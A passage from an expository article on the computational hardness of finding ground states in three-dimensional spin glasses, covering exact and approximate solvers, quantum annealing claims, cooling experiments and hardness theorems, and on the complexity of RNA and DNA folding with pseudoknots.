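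As far as Caracciolo and colleagues knew, the largest three-dimensional lattices solved by branch-and-cut were 12 × 12 × 12, or 1,728 spins. The record for two-dimensional lattices has almost 60,000 times as many spins. Rehfeldt, Koch and Shinano have since presented a faster program for networks with few links per site, and solved several standard test problems that nobody had solved before (*Faster exact solution of sparse MaxCut and QUBO problems*, 2022).

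### Random couplings and worst cases

In Barahona's magnets, most couplings are zero and the rest form a few carefully routed chains. The Edwards–Anderson model sets its couplings at random, so it would almost never produce such a magnet. Random spin glasses are still hard for every exact program that anyone has tried. Zhang and Kamenev (2025), in *Computational complexity of three-dimensional Ising spin glass*, cite a running time for branch-and-cut that grows as about 2^(N/100) on typical lattices of N spins. At that rate, going from 1,728 spins to 5,627 would multiply the time by about 500 billion.

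This growth is exponential, but much slower than that of a search through all 2^N configurations. Branch-and-cut can even take fewer steps than methods that are faster for very large systems. One such method sweeps through a cube layer by layer and records, for each arrangement of the current layer, the lowest possible energy of the layers behind it. A layer has N^(2/3) spins, so the sweep takes roughly 2^(N^(2/3)) steps. For 1,000 spins that is 2^100, compared with 2^10 from the branch-and-cut formula, and the sweep becomes faster only beyond a million spins.

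Zhang and Kamenev also cite a proof, which assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that no method can do better than 2^(N^(2/3)) for large N. If OpenAI's refutation of the hypothesis is correct, the proof no longer establishes this limit. Either way, it does not show that random couplings are hard.

Caracciolo and colleagues describe tests of branch-and-cut on random networks with varying proportions of negative bonds. The program finished quickly when nearly all the bonds were positive, but its running time rose sharply near the proportion at which the system changes from an ordinary magnet to a spin glass. Nobody has proved that typical three-dimensional spin glasses are hard, though theorems exist for models in which every spin interacts with every other.

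### How easy it is to get close

Near-optimal states are much easier to find than exact ground states. Zhang argues that approximation is also infeasible for NP-complete magnets, but his argument rules out only methods whose running time stays polynomial even when the permitted error shrinks as the system grows. Because energies are whole numbers, such a method could make the error small enough to reveal the exact answer.

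On a cubic lattice, a simple method can approximate the ground-state energy to within any fixed percentage in time proportional to the number of spins. It divides the lattice into cubes with sides of b spins, finds each cube's ground state separately, and then puts the cubes back one at a time, reversing all the spins in a cube if that lowers the energy of its bonds with the cubes already in place. Only one bond in b runs between cubes. If all couplings are +1 or −1, the resulting energy is at most 3/b per spin above the true minimum of about −1.8 per spin. Cubes with sides of 10 spins therefore guarantee an error below 17%. A guarantee of 1% would need cubes of nearly 5 million spins, far more than any exact solver can handle, so in practice researchers use methods without guarantees.

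Most of these methods imitate slow cooling. Simulated annealing makes random changes to one configuration while gradually lowering the temperature. Population annealing cools many copies at once, and regularly duplicates the low-energy copies and discards others. Parallel tempering runs copies at several temperatures and swaps them between temperatures. According to *Problem hardness of diluted Ising models* (2025), earlier work on the three-dimensional Edwards–Anderson model found population annealing better than simulated annealing at reaching ground states, and about as efficient as parallel tempering. Outperforming simulated annealing is therefore not enough to show that a new method outperforms the best classical ones.

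### Machine-learned and quantum searches

*Demonstrating Real Advantage of Machine-Learning-Enhanced Monte Carlo for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) tested Global Annealing, a method in which a trained model proposes changes to many spins at once as the temperature falls. Global Annealing consistently outperformed simulated annealing on lattices of 10³ and 14³ spins, but population annealing was better on most of the 10³ lattices. Global Annealing's running time depended only weakly on how hard a particular lattice was, which is an advantage on difficult lattices. The study did not establish how the time needed to find exact ground states grows with lattice size.

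Zhang and Kamenev used a quantum annealer, a machine built by D-Wave that represents each spin with a small superconducting circuit. It starts with a strong field that lets every spin flip easily between up and down, then weakens the field until the spins settle. Zhang and Kamenev collected hundreds or thousands of low-energy states and then improved them on an ordinary computer. Their program compared two states, found connected clusters of spins that differed between them, and reversed a cluster whenever this lowered the energy.

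For a system of 958 spins, Zhang and Kamenev divided 500 states into 25 groups, and every group led to the same final state. For 5,627 spins, they divided 4,000 states into 80 groups, most of which led to different final states. Combining these results in two larger groups gave two states, with energies of −8961.40 and −8961.11, that differed by a single cluster of 67 spins. They believe the lower-energy state is the ground state. They estimate that the effort grows as about 2^(N/1000), much more slowly than with branch-and-cut.

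The two rates are for different tasks, because branch-and-cut also proves that its answer is optimal. Zhang and Kamenev say that their result is exact only in a probabilistic sense. When 25 groups agree, the answer is probably right, but all the groups come from the same machine and could be biased towards the same wrong valley. The growth rate is also uncertain, because the machine's lattice is always 12 cells thick, so larger systems are wider but no thicker. A sweep across such a slab takes time exponential in only the square root of N, so these tests cannot show how the effort grows for a true cube. Parallel tempering with similar cluster moves would be a more suitable comparison than branch-and-cut.

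Other claims about quantum computers concern approximate answers. *Toward quantum scaling advantage in approximate optimization* (2025) compared a D-Wave machine with a classical program running on a single graphics processor, using three-dimensional spin glasses as the test. Both reached energies within about 1% of the minimum in a time that grew as a power of the system's size. For energies within 0.5%, neither had a reliable best running time on the largest systems, and the time began to rise in a way that suggested exponential growth. The paper describes a quantum advantage as possible on future machines.

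Some theoretical work supports that hope. Baldwin (2026), in *Reaching states below the threshold energy in spin glasses via quantum annealing*, calculated that quantum annealing reaches lower energies than simulated annealing in some cases. His models connect every spin with every other and let the spins vary continuously, so the result does not carry over directly to a cubic lattice. The comparison is also again with simulated annealing, the weaker classical baseline.

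Classical methods are also improving. *Linear-time classical approximate optimization of cubic-lattice classical spin glasses* (2025) presents a method whose running time is proportional to the number of spins. *Cluster moves with an entropic reservoir accelerate low-temperature simulations* (2026) speeds up simulations of cold three-dimensional spin glasses by flipping whole clusters of spins. None of these learned, quantum or classical searches can prove that a state it finds is a ground state, and for a lattice of several thousand spins there is usually no exact answer to check the result against.

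## Spin glasses: what cooling reaches

Simulated annealing imitates the slow cooling of a real material, but real spin glasses don't reach their ground states by cooling either. In *Spin-glass dynamics*, Dahlberg, González-Adalid Pemartín and colleagues (2024) conclude from five decades of experiments that a spin glass essentially cannot reach thermal equilibrium below its freezing temperature, Tg.

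Cannella and Mydosh found the first clear sign of freezing in 1972, in alloys of gold and iron. As an alloy cooled, its response to a weak alternating magnetic field rose to a sharp peak and then fell. Later experiments on alloys of silver and manganese showed that raising the field's frequency from 16 Hz to 2.8 MHz moved the peak by only about 0.05 K. The shift would have been much larger if separate grains were freezing one by one, so the peak suggested a change in the whole material, like the freezing of water. Below the freezing temperature, Tg, the spins stay close to fixed directions that look random.

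### Ageing and memory

A spin glass keeps changing after it freezes. Experimenters can show this by cooling a sample in a magnetic field, waiting, and then switching the field off. The remaining magnetisation decays roughly with the logarithm of time. On a logarithmic time scale, it usually falls fastest when the time since the field went off is about equal to the waiting time, so a sample that has waited a day responds more slowly than one that has waited an hour. Physicists call this ageing. Heating the sample above Tg resets its age to zero.

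The usual explanation is that regions of well-adjusted spins slowly grow. Changing a larger region means crossing a higher barrier, so growth keeps slowing. According to Dahlberg and colleagues, simulations can reach equilibrium below Tg only for fairly small lattices, and no experiment has reached it.

In *Memory and Chaos Effects in Spin Glasses* (1998), Jonason, Vincent and colleagues measured how an insulating compound of cadmium, chromium, indium and sulphur responded to a weak magnetic field that oscillated once every 25 seconds. The compound has a glass transition temperature (Tg) of 16.7 K. To get a reference curve, they cooled the sample to 5 K at 0.1 K per minute and heated it again at the same rate. Then they repeated the cooling but stopped at 12 K for seven hours, during which the response fell as the sample aged.

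When cooling resumed, the response returned to the reference curve within a few kelvin. The seven hours at 12 K had no visible effect at lower temperatures. But when the researchers heated the sample without stopping, the response dipped again around 12 K, as it had after the seven-hour stop. In another run, they paused the cooling for seven hours at 12 K and then for 40 hours at 9 K, and both dips reappeared on heating.

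This memory has limits. Jonason and colleagues noted that ageing at a second temperature slowly erases the first dip if the two temperatures are very close. *Memory and Rejuvenation in Glassy Systems* (2023) also reports memory loss in a single crystal of copper with 8% manganese.

To explain these results, Jonason and colleagues suggested that the favoured arrangement of the spins changes with temperature, so progress toward equilibrium at 12 K helps little at 9 K. The memory might survive because large clusters of spins stay frozen at 9 K while smaller ones rearrange around them. Barriers in a fixed landscape cannot easily explain the results, because time spent at a higher temperature would help the system cross those barriers and bring it closer to equilibrium at lower temperatures too.

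They also tested the effect of the cooling rate by cooling the sample from 17 K to 12 K in about two minutes, one hour or five and a half hours. The slowly cooled sample started slightly closer to equilibrium, but its response approached the same value as the others. When they varied the rate only above 14 K and always cooled quickly from there to 12 K, the later ageing was identical, so slow cooling helped only in the last two kelvin. These experiments measured magnetic response, not energy, so they do not show how far above the ground state the sample was.

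### How the energy falls with slower cooling

Residual energy is the energy left above the ground state after cooling. Nobody knows the ground state of a piece of alloy, so researchers study residual energy in simulations. Grest, Soukoulis and Levin did this for five spin-glass models in *Cooling-rate dependence for the spin-glass ground-state energy* (1986). They defined the cooling rate, r, as the drop in temperature at each stage divided by the number of Monte Carlo steps spent at that stage.

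In both two-dimensional models, the residual energy fell as about r^0.25, so cooling 10,000 times more slowly reduced it by a factor of about ten. In the other three models, which were a cubic lattice, a lattice two layers thick, and a system in which every spin interacts with every other, it fell only as 1/ln(1/r). Under this law, slowing the cooling from r = 10⁻⁴ to r = 10⁻⁸ halves the residual energy, and halving it again requires r = 10⁻¹⁶.

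Grest and colleagues noticed that the same division separates computationally easy problems from hard ones. A matching algorithm finds the ground state of a flat lattice in polynomial time, while the other three problems are NP-hard. They speculated that this difference in computational difficulty might explain the difference in cooling.

Another possible explanation is that three-dimensional spin glasses freeze at a temperature above zero, whereas flat ones do not. The two-layer lattice helps to decide between the two explanations. Barahona proved that finding its ground state is NP-hard, but physicists expect that, like a flat lattice, it does not freeze at any temperature above zero. Its logarithmic cooling therefore supports the complexity explanation, if the simulations covered a wide enough range of cooling rates to distinguish a logarithm from a power law with a small exponent.

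The logarithmic law in three dimensions is also uncertain. Chowdhury, Aadit and colleagues (2025) report in *Pushing the Boundary of Quantum Advantage in Hard Combinatorial Optimization* that the residual energy of cubic spin glasses falls as a power of the annealing time, both in Monte Carlo simulations and on quantum annealers. Much of their data comes from simulated quantum annealing, which may not follow the same law as thermal cooling. For some methods, the residual energy also leveled off in longer runs.

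Even where the time needed for cooling grows only as a power of the system's size, cooling can be much slower than a good algorithm. *Dual time scales in simulated annealing of a two-dimensional Ising spin glass* (Rubin, Xu and Sandvik, 2016) found that the time needed for the energy to settle grows as about L^10.3 for a lattice of side L. Doubling L multiplies this time by nearly 1,300, but multiplies the running time of the best matching program by less than five. The overall pattern of spins settles sooner, in a time growing as L^8.3.

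### Easy ground states that cooling reaches slowly

David Huse and Daniel Fisher rejected the conjecture in the year it appeared. In *Residual energies after slow cooling of disordered systems* (1986), they argued that the residual energy of frustrated systems generally falls as a power of 1/ln τ, where τ is the total cooling time, however hard the ground state is to compute. They attributed this partly to small groups of spins that have two arrangements with nearly equal energies.

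A simple calculation shows why such groups cool slowly. If a barrier of height B separates a group's two arrangements, crossing it takes about e^(B/kT) steps, so in a run of τ steps the group stops moving when kT falls to about B/ln τ. If the arrangements differ in energy by much more than B/ln τ, the group has probably settled in the better one. Otherwise it may well be stuck in the worse one. If all small energy differences are equally common, the share of groups at risk is proportional to 1/ln τ, and so is the excess energy of each stuck group. The total residual energy is then proportional to 1/(ln τ)², so increasing the run from a million steps to a trillion reduces it by only a factor of four. Yet a computer can find the ground state by comparing two energies for each group.

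Huse and Fisher expected logarithmic cooling in random-field magnets too. The ferromagnetic version has only positive bonds, so its ground state is easy to compute even though the field pulls some spins up and others down. Angles d'Auriac, Preissmann and Rammal (1985), in *The random field Ising model*, proved this by adding two sites to the lattice, one for "up" and one for "down", and linking each spin to the one its field favours. Each link is as strong as the bond or field it represents. Every arrangement of the spins then corresponds to a cut of the network into an "up" part and a "down" part, and the lowest-energy arrangement corresponds to the cut with the smallest total strength, which fast algorithms can find.

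For example, a magnet could have three spins in a row, joined by bonds of strength 3, with fields of +4, −2 and −2. With all three spins up, the cut severs the links for the second and third fields, which have a total strength of 4. With only the first spin up, the cut severs one bond of strength 3. This is the smallest cut, so it gives the ground state, which has an energy of −8, compared with −6 when all spins are up. But if all the spins start out pointing up, flipping any one of them raises the energy, so the magnet can get stuck there even though its ground state is easy to compute.

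In a large random-field magnet, whole regions can point the wrong way. A region can reverse only if its boundary moves past places where strong local fields pin it. Jonason and colleagues point out that such magnets, unlike spin glasses, have the same equilibrium state throughout their low-temperature phase, so time spent at higher temperatures matters and the cooling rate has a strong effect. A random-field magnet can therefore depend more on its cooling rate than a spin glass does, even though its ground state is easy to compute.

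XOR-SAT shows an even larger difference between computing and cooling. In an XOR-SAT puzzle, every variable is 0 or 1, and each equation requires the sum of certain variables to be odd or even. If x + y + z is odd and x + y + w is even, adding the two equations shows that z + w is odd. Gaussian elimination repeats this step to solve a puzzle with N variables in at most about N³ operations.

The puzzle becomes a physical model if each variable is a spin and the energy is the number of violated equations. Bellitti, Ricci-Tersenghi and Scardicchio (2021), in *Entropic barriers as a reason for hardness*, ran simulated annealing on puzzles with 100,000 variables and 100,000 equations. Each equation had three variables and each variable appeared in three equations. They built every puzzle to have a solution. Their slowest cooling was 1,000 times slower than their fastest, but the energy still approached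 a positive value, close to a theoretical threshold of about 1,800 violated equations.

The search takes exponential time mainly because very few paths lead from the threshold to a solution, not because the energy barriers are high. Bellitti and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that cannot jump over large barriers, and it found solutions about as efficiently as the best methods designed to cross them. In their calculations, the scarcity of paths also slows quantum annealing. *How we are leading a 3-XORSAT challenge* (2021) compares the search to looking for the hole on a golf course.

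Gaussian elimination succeeds because it uses an exact algebraic structure that local changes to the spins cannot use. It fails if even a small share of the constraints are of another kind. It also does not help when the equations contradict one another and the task is to satisfy as many as possible. For this task, according to *Introduction to Phase Transitions in Random Optimization Problems* (2007), no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than half the maximum unless P = NP, and random guessing achieves half on average.

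Slow cooling is therefore not a reliable sign of NP-hardness. Inferring slow cooling from NP-hardness is better supported because, as with soap films, cooling can't always find an NP-hard ground state in polynomial time unless every problem in NP is easy. But it may fail only for couplings very different from the random ones in an alloy.

### The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model

For random couplings, most known theorems concern models less realistic than a cubic lattice but easier to analyse. In the best-known one, introduced by David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick in 1975, every spin interacts with every other. The couplings follow a bell curve, with a typical size of 1/√N for N spins. Each spin receives about N random pushes, which partly cancel and add up to about √N times a single push, so this scaling keeps the total about the same in systems of any size.

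Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's solution of their model gave a negative entropy at low temperatures, which is impossible for a system with discrete arrangements. Giorgio Parisi found the correct solution in 1979. It gives a ground-state energy of about −0.763 per spin for large N, compared with nearly zero for a random arrangement.

Andrea Montanari found an algorithm that gets within any chosen percentage of this energy, such as 1% or 0.1%, with a probability that approaches 1 as N grows. Its running time is proportional to N², and so to the number of couplings, but the constant increases with the accuracy required. The algorithm lets each spin take any value between −1 and +1. It starts with all spins near zero, moves them outwards in many small steps, then rounds each one to −1 or +1.

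The guarantee depends on an assumption about the overlap between arrangements. The overlap of two arrangements is the average product of their corresponding spins. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they differ in half their spins, and −1 if every spin is opposite. Montanari assumed that, at low temperatures, the overlaps between typical arrangements fill a range with no gaps. Physicists widely believe this, but no one had proved it when he published the algorithm.

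Montanari's result is compatible with the logarithmic cooling law that Grest and colleagues found when every spin interacts with every other. If the residual energy per spin depends only on the cooling rate, keeping the error within a fixed limit takes the same number of steps per spin in a system of any size. That number may be enormous, because under the logarithmic law it grows exponentially as the limit shrinks.

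### The overlap gap property

Some related models do have an overlap gap, meaning that any two near-optimal arrangements are either very similar or very different. For instance, every pair might have an overlap above 0.9 or below 0.2. This overlap gap property prevents a large class of algorithms from finding near-optimal arrangements.

The class consists of stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the couplings change slightly. The argument starts with one random set of couplings and gradually replaces it with an unrelated set, and the algorithm runs on the current couplings at each stage.

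The first output has an overlap of 1 with itself. If the algorithm always succeeds, its last output is near-optimal for unrelated couplings and has an overlap close to 0 with the first. Since each output differs only slightly from the one before, some output must have an overlap of, say, 0.5 with the first. In these models the gap also holds between near-optimal arrangements for different stages of the replacement, so that output can't be near-optimal and the algorithm fails at that stage. The couplings at every stage are as random as the original ones, so the failure is not due to a specially chosen bad case.

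Researchers have applied this argument to models in which spins interact in groups of four, six or any larger even number, to random versions of satisfiability, and to the search for large sets of unlinked sites in a network. In XOR-SAT the solutions form widely separated clusters, but Gaussian elimination still finds one. Changing one equation can change a large part of the solution it finds, so Gaussian elimination is not stable and the argument does not rule it out.

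### Gapped states and low-degree algorithms

The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model probably has no such gap near its ground state, but it contains other states that seem hard to find. A gapped state is a local minimum in which flipping any single spin raises the energy by at least a fixed amount that does not shrink as N grows. In an ordinary local minimum, some flips may raise the energy by almost nothing. The model has exponentially many gapped states, but Huang and Sellke (2025), in *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses*, proved that a broad class of algorithms almost never finds one. Their result also covers states in which a small fraction of the spins fail this condition.

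The theorem covers algorithms whose outputs are polynomials in the couplings, rounded to −1 or +1. The degree, D, is the largest number of couplings multiplied together in any term. For example, multiplying a list of N numbers by the table of couplings ten times gives polynomials of degree 10. Many methods that repeatedly update the spins are close to polynomials of low degree.

Huang and Sellke showed that if D grows more slowly than N (D = o(N)), the probability of finding a gapped state tends to zero. This probability is at most (D/N)^c for a positive constant c, provided the outputs do not become too large before rounding. For algorithms whose output changes at most in proportion to the change in the couplings, it is at most e^(−cN). The proof again changes the couplings gradually. Given the algorithm's output for one set of couplings, a slightly changed set very probably has no gapped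 state at a medium distance from that output.

The theorem needs no unproved assumption for this class of algorithms. Extending it to all algorithms requires a rule of thumb that polynomials of degree D can do roughly what other algorithms can do in time e^D. If the rule holds here, finding a gapped state takes exponential time, about as long as trying every arrangement, because polynomials of every degree below order N fail.

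The rule has known exceptions. Huang and Sellke mention XOR-SAT and cite a proof that the rule can fail even under favourable conditions. Another exception is finding the shortest route through a network with random distances, which fast algorithms can do even though the probability of an overlap gap approaches 1 as the network grows. Huang and Sellke point out that this probability approaches 1 very slowly. They tentatively propose that a gap is good evidence of hardness only if the chance of its absence shrinks faster than any power of 1/N.

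Huang and Sellke also studied Langevin dynamics, which describes a physical system that moves downhill in energy while heat gives it random kicks. They considered spherical spin glasses, where the spins can be any real numbers whose squares add up to N. The counterpart of a gapped state there is a well, a point where the energy curves upwards in nearly every direction. They proved that, with no magnetic field, the probability that the system is in a well after any fixed time is exponentially small in N.

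This theorem requires the time to stay fixed while N grows. A laboratory sample has perhaps 10^20 spins, and each can flip about once per picosecond, or about 10^17 times in a day. But the theorem gives no threshold for how large N must be for a given time, so it may not apply to a sample that ages for a day. The result also changes in a strong enough magnetic field, which makes the landscape so simple that Langevin dynamics quickly reaches the ground state.

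### The energy where efficient methods stop

For pure spherical spin glasses, in which spins interact in groups of p (with p at least 3), theory gives the exact energy at which known efficient methods stop. Physicists had long predicted that cooling would stop at an energy of −2√((p − 1)/p) per spin. For p = 3, this threshold is about −1.633, while the ground-state energy is about −1.657, so efficient methods can get within 1.5% of the minimum. The gap grows with p because the threshold never falls below −2, while the ground-state energy keeps falling slowly.

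Several algorithms and low-temperature Langevin dynamics provably get as close to the threshold as one likes. Sellke (2025) proved in *Tight Low Degree Hardness for Optimizing Pure Spherical Spin Glasses* that polynomials of any fixed degree cannot get below it. In these models, every point below the threshold where the energy is nearly level lies in a well, so an algorithm that got below the threshold could continue downhill into one. As the couplings change gradually, so does the well's position, and Sellke showed how to track it. This would give a more restricted kind of algorithm that also gets below the threshold, but he and Huang had already proved that none exists.

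The theorem covers only polynomials of fixed degree, so the evidence for hardness exactly at the threshold is weaker than the evidence about gapped states. For even p of 4 or more, polynomials of degree o(N) also fail to get arbitrarily close to the ground state, but that result leaves open a range of energies between the two limits. In this family, at least, a simple physical process does as well as any known efficient algorithm.

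Many real glasses are marginally stable, meaning that some small rearrangement requires almost no energy. Freya Behrens and colleagues proposed in 2022 that "omnipresent marginal stability in glasses is a consequence of computational hardness". Stable states would then be rare in nature because no efficient process can find them. The theorem about gapped states supports this conjecture for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model.

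XOR-SAT shows that the conjecture can't hold for every glassy system. Bellitti and colleagues studied puzzles in which flipping any variable in a solution violates three equations, so every solution is a gapped state. Gaussian elimination finds a solution in polynomial time, but simulated annealing stops near the energy where states become marginally stable. Marginal stability in this case comes from the limits of local motion rather than the difficulty of the problem. The conjecture is more plausible for systems without the algebraic structure that Gaussian elimination uses, but there is no comparable theorem for a cubic lattice or an alloy.

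### D-Wave's claims about spin glasses

A quantum annealer is also a physical system that settles into low-energy states. D-Wave has made two claims about its machines, the first of which is about how quickly they lower the energy. *Quantum critical dynamics in a 5000-qubit programmable spin glass* (2022) reported that the energy of three-dimensional spin glasses fell faster with annealing time on the machine than in comparable classical simulations. Annealing ten times longer reduced the residual energy by a factor of about 6.1 on the machine and 3.2 in a standard simulation of quantum annealing.

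Chowdhury and colleagues disputed this with a different version of the simulation, which runs many linked copies of the lattice and keeps the best. With 2,850 copies of a 2,687-spin lattice, the simulation's residual energy fell slightly faster than the quantum annealer's. Parallel tempering with cluster moves reached even lower energies for the same amount of computing. The large number of copies suggests that the quantum annealer is efficient, but the original data do not show an advantage in optimisation. Chowdhury and colleagues did not dispute that the annealer's quantum motion might be hard to simulate.

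D-Wave's second claim is about that motion. In March 2025, Andrew King and colleagues reported in *Science* that a D-Wave machine had simulated the quantum dynamics of spin glasses in cases beyond the reach of classical computers. They quickly reduced the field that lets the spins flip, then measured the correlations between spins. For the hardest cases, they estimated that a leading classical method would need nearly a million years on the Frontier supercomputer.

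Two groups posted classical simulations the same month. Joseph Tindall of the Flatiron Institute and his colleagues used tensor networks, which represent a quantum state as many small linked tables. They reported accuracy at least as good as the machine's on several two- and three-dimensional lattices. Linda Mauron and Giuseppe Carleo of EPFL described the quantum state with a formula that has a limited number of adjustable parameters. They reported comparable accuracy on three-dimensional lattices of up to 128 spins.

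D-Wave's researchers replied that neither group had reproduced the full range of their experiments, which included larger systems and lattices with many more links per spin. The two groups' results weaken D-Wave's claim most for ordinary two- and three-dimensional lattices, where classical methods now handle many cases. For the densely linked systems, the claim still rests on the failure of known classical methods, and the estimate of a million years applies to only one of those methods. Changing the field quickly also leaves a spin glass well above its ground state, so simulating this motion successfully would not show that the machine can solve NP-hard problems efficiently.

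## RNA and DNA strands: where easy folding turns hard

A computer can quickly find the ground state of a flat spin glass without a field, but the same task is NP-hard in three dimensions. Similarly, the best fold of an RNA or DNA strand is easy to compute if the bonds within the strand never cross, but NP-hard to find if they may cross, even in some very simple models.

### Base pairs, nested folds and pseudoknots

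RNA is a chain of four kinds of base, written A, C, G and U, and DNA has T in place of U. C bonds with G, and A bonds with U or T. RNA also has a weaker G–U pair, which the examples below leave out. DNA usually consists of two matching strands wound around each other, but most RNA is a single strand that folds back on itself so that its own bases pair. Some RNAs, like proteins, need a particular shape to work. These include ribozymes, which speed up chemical reactions.

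The secondary structure of a strand is the list of its base pairs, with each base in at most one pair. Runs of neighbouring pairs form short double helices, which pack together into a three-dimensional shape. In a nested structure, any two pairs lie either side by side or one inside the other, like brackets in a formula. In a pseudoknot, some pairs cross, so that one base of a pair lies between the two bases of another pair and its partner lies outside them.

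In the strand GGAACCUU, every possible G–C pair encloses both As but neither U, so it crosses every possible A–U pair. A nested fold can therefore have two G–C pairs or two A–U pairs but not both, while a fold with crossings can have all four. A real strand this short could not bend sharply enough to form any of these folds, but it is long enough to show how the algorithms work.

### Finding the best nested fold

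In the simplest energy model, each base pair lowers the energy by 1. In 1978, Ruth Nussinov and colleagues published a fast method for finding the lowest-energy nested fold. It uses dynamic programming, which solves the problem for short stretches of the strand, stores the answers in a table, and combines them into answers for longer stretches.

Let M(i, j) be the largest number of pairs that bases i to j can form among themselves. Base i either stays unpaired or pairs with some base k. If it pairs with k, no other pair may cross that pair, so the bases between i and k fold independently of the bases after k. M(i, j) is therefore the largest of these values:

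- M(i+1, j), if base i stays unpaired
- 1 + M(i+1, k−1) + M(k+1, j), for each base k that can pair with base i

In GGAACCUU, no stretch of three bases or fewer can form a pair. Among the stretches of four, GAAC and ACCU can each form one. Working upwards in this way fills the table until only the whole strand remains, and its first G has three options:

| First G | Calculation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
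| stays unpaired | M(2, 8) | 2 |
| pairs with base 5 | 1 + M(2, 4) + M(6, 8) = 1 + 0 + 0 | 1 |
| pairs with base 6 | 1 + M(2, 5) + M(7, 8) = 1 + 1 + 0 | 2 |

The best nested fold has two pairs. A strand of n bases has about n²/2 stretches, and each requires at most n comparisons, so the running time grows as n³. According to *Designing RNA Secondary Structures is Hard* (2017), Bringmann and colleagues later found a method slightly faster than cubic.

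The same approach works for the nearest-neighbour model, which most practical programs use. Its energies come from experiments. Each stack of two neighbouring base pairs has an energy that depends on the bases involved, and most loops of unpaired bases add an energy penalty.

In 1990 John McCaskill showed that dynamic programming can also compute the partition function. The recursion is the same, except that it adds up the options instead of choosing the largest, and multiplies the values for independent parts instead of adding them. If x = e^(1/kT) is the weight of one pair, then

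Z(i, j) = Z(i+1, j) + the sum over k of x · Z(i+1, k−1) · Z(k+1, j)

For GGAACCUU this gives Z = 1 + 8x + 2x², because the strand has one fold with no pairs, eight with one pair and two with two pairs. When kT is 1, Z is about 37.5, and the strand spends 39% of its time in the two best folds and 58% in folds with a single pair.

Finding a sequence that folds into a given structure can be hard even when predicting how a sequence folds is easy. *Designing RNA Secondary Structures is Hard* proves that this reverse problem is NP-complete for nested structures if some positions must have particular bases. It leaves open whether the problem is hard without that condition.

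### A packing puzzle in 49 bases

The recursion works because a pair separates the bases inside it from those outside. If pairs may cross, a base inside can pair with one outside. The best fold of the inner stretch then depends on which outer bases are still free, so storing one number per stretch is no longer enough.

Crossings alone do not make the problem hard. If the energy depends only on the number of pairs, and any pairs may cross, then any A can pair with any U and any C with any G. The maximum number of pairs is the smaller of the counts of A and U, plus the smaller of the counts of C and G. The problem becomes hard when the energy depends on which pairs are neighbours, as it does in real helices. In the stacking model, the energy falls by 1 for each pair that has another pair directly inside it.

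In 2000 Rune Lyngsø and Christian Pedersen, and separately Tatsuya Akutsu, proved that finding the lowest-energy fold with pseudoknots is NP-hard. Lyngsø gave a simple proof for the stacking model in 2004, which Ducloz, Shalaby and Woods (2025), in *Algorithmic hardness of the partition function for nucleic acid strands*, adapted for their own results. He translated bin packing into a strand in which each item is a run of Cs and each bin is a run of Gs. Single As separate the runs, and they can't pair because the strand contains no U or T. Six items of sizes 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3 with two bins of capacity 10 become a strand of 49 bases:

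```
CCCC A CCCC A CCC A CCC A CCC A CCC AAA GGGGGGGGGG A GGGGGGGGGG
```

A run of four Cs forms three stacks if it pairs as a block with one run of Gs, and a run of three forms two. Splitting a run loses at least one stack. The six runs can therefore form at most 14 stacks, and they reach 14 only if the items fit into the bins. The items do fit here, with one 4 and two 3s in each bin, but the resulting fold has crossing pairs. In a nested fold, the Cs must pair with the Gs in order, which splits the third run between the two bins and leaves at most 13 stacks. Dynamic programming finds the best nested fold in cubic time, but deciding whether such a strand can reach its maximum amounts to solving the packing puzzle.

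This construction is far more compact than those for proteins. Berger and Leighton's cube needs 512,000 H beads for the same six items. The RNA and DNA construction can encode a puzzle with 200 items and 50 bins of capacity 100 in about 10,000 bases, a third the length of the coronavirus genome. But a real strand of this kind would not behave like the model, because long runs of G tend to form four-stranded structures and the model allows pairings that the strand could not physically reach.

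Some kinds of pseudoknot are still manageable. In *A dynamic programming algorithm for RNA structure prediction including pseudoknots*, Rivas and Eddy described a method that handles a large class of them. For a strand of n bases, it takes time proportional to n⁶ and storage proportional to n⁴, so doubling the length multiplies the time by 64. In *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*, Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues (2025) ran one such program, pknots, but left out pseudoknots for strands longer than 250 bases because the program needed too much time or memory.

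In *Predicting RNA Secondary Structures with Arbitrary Pseudoknots*, Ieong, Kao and colleagues gave an approximation method that finds at least a third of the maximum number of stacks in time proportional to the length of the strand. For planar structures, whose pairs can be drawn on both sides of the strand without any lines crossing, they guarantee at least half the maximum in cubic time. They also proved that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard for planar structures, whereas planar spin glasses without a field are easy to solve.

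### Counting folds, and folding many strands

The relevant class for the partition function is #P (pronounced "sharp P"), which contains problems of counting the solutions to a puzzle when a computer can check each solution in polynomial time. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in this class. Counting solutions shows whether any exist, so a #P-hard problem is also NP-hard, and probably much harder than any problem in NP.

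Ducloz and colleagues proved that computing the partition function Z is #P-hard for a single strand with pseudoknots in the stacking model. Their main step was to show that anyone who can compute Z can also count the folds at each energy. For the nested folds of GGAACCUU, suppose we know only that Z has the form a + bx + cx², where a, b and c are the numbers of folds at each energy. Doubling all the energies, which in this model has the same effect as halving the temperature, replaces x with x², and tripling them replaces it with x³. The values of Z at the original, doubled and tripled energies give three linear equations, whose only solution is a = 1, b = 8 and c = 2.

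The number of best folds then gives the number of ways to pack the bins. The 49-base strand has 432 folds with 14 stacks. Each way of dividing the items into two groups accounts for 72 of these folds, because the groups can swap bins and the three items in each bin can go in any order. So there are 432/72 = 6 ways to divide the items. Ducloz and colleagues used a version of the puzzle with exactly four items per bin and proved that counting its solutions is #P-complete, meaning both #P-hard and in #P.

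Folding several strands together can be hard even without pseudoknots. A fold is free of pseudoknots if the strands can be placed around a circle in some order so that the lines joining paired bases don't cross. The number of possible orders grows from 6 for four strands to about 10^17 for twenty. For any fixed number of strands, polynomial-time algorithms can compute both the lowest energy and the partition function. Anne Condon, Monir Hajiaghayi and Chris Thachuk proved in 2021 that finding the lowest energy is NP-hard if the number of strands can grow, even in the model that only counts base pairs. Ducloz and colleagues proved that computing the partition function is #P-hard in that setting. These results matter more for DNA nanotechnology, where a design may use hundreds of strands, than for a typical RNA in a cell.

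Both models leave out the energy penalty for unpaired loops and the effect of temperature on bond strength. Ducloz and colleagues list the hardness of the nearest-neighbour model as an open question in both settings. Condon and colleagues think a more detailed model is unlikely to make the problem easier, but nobody has proved this.

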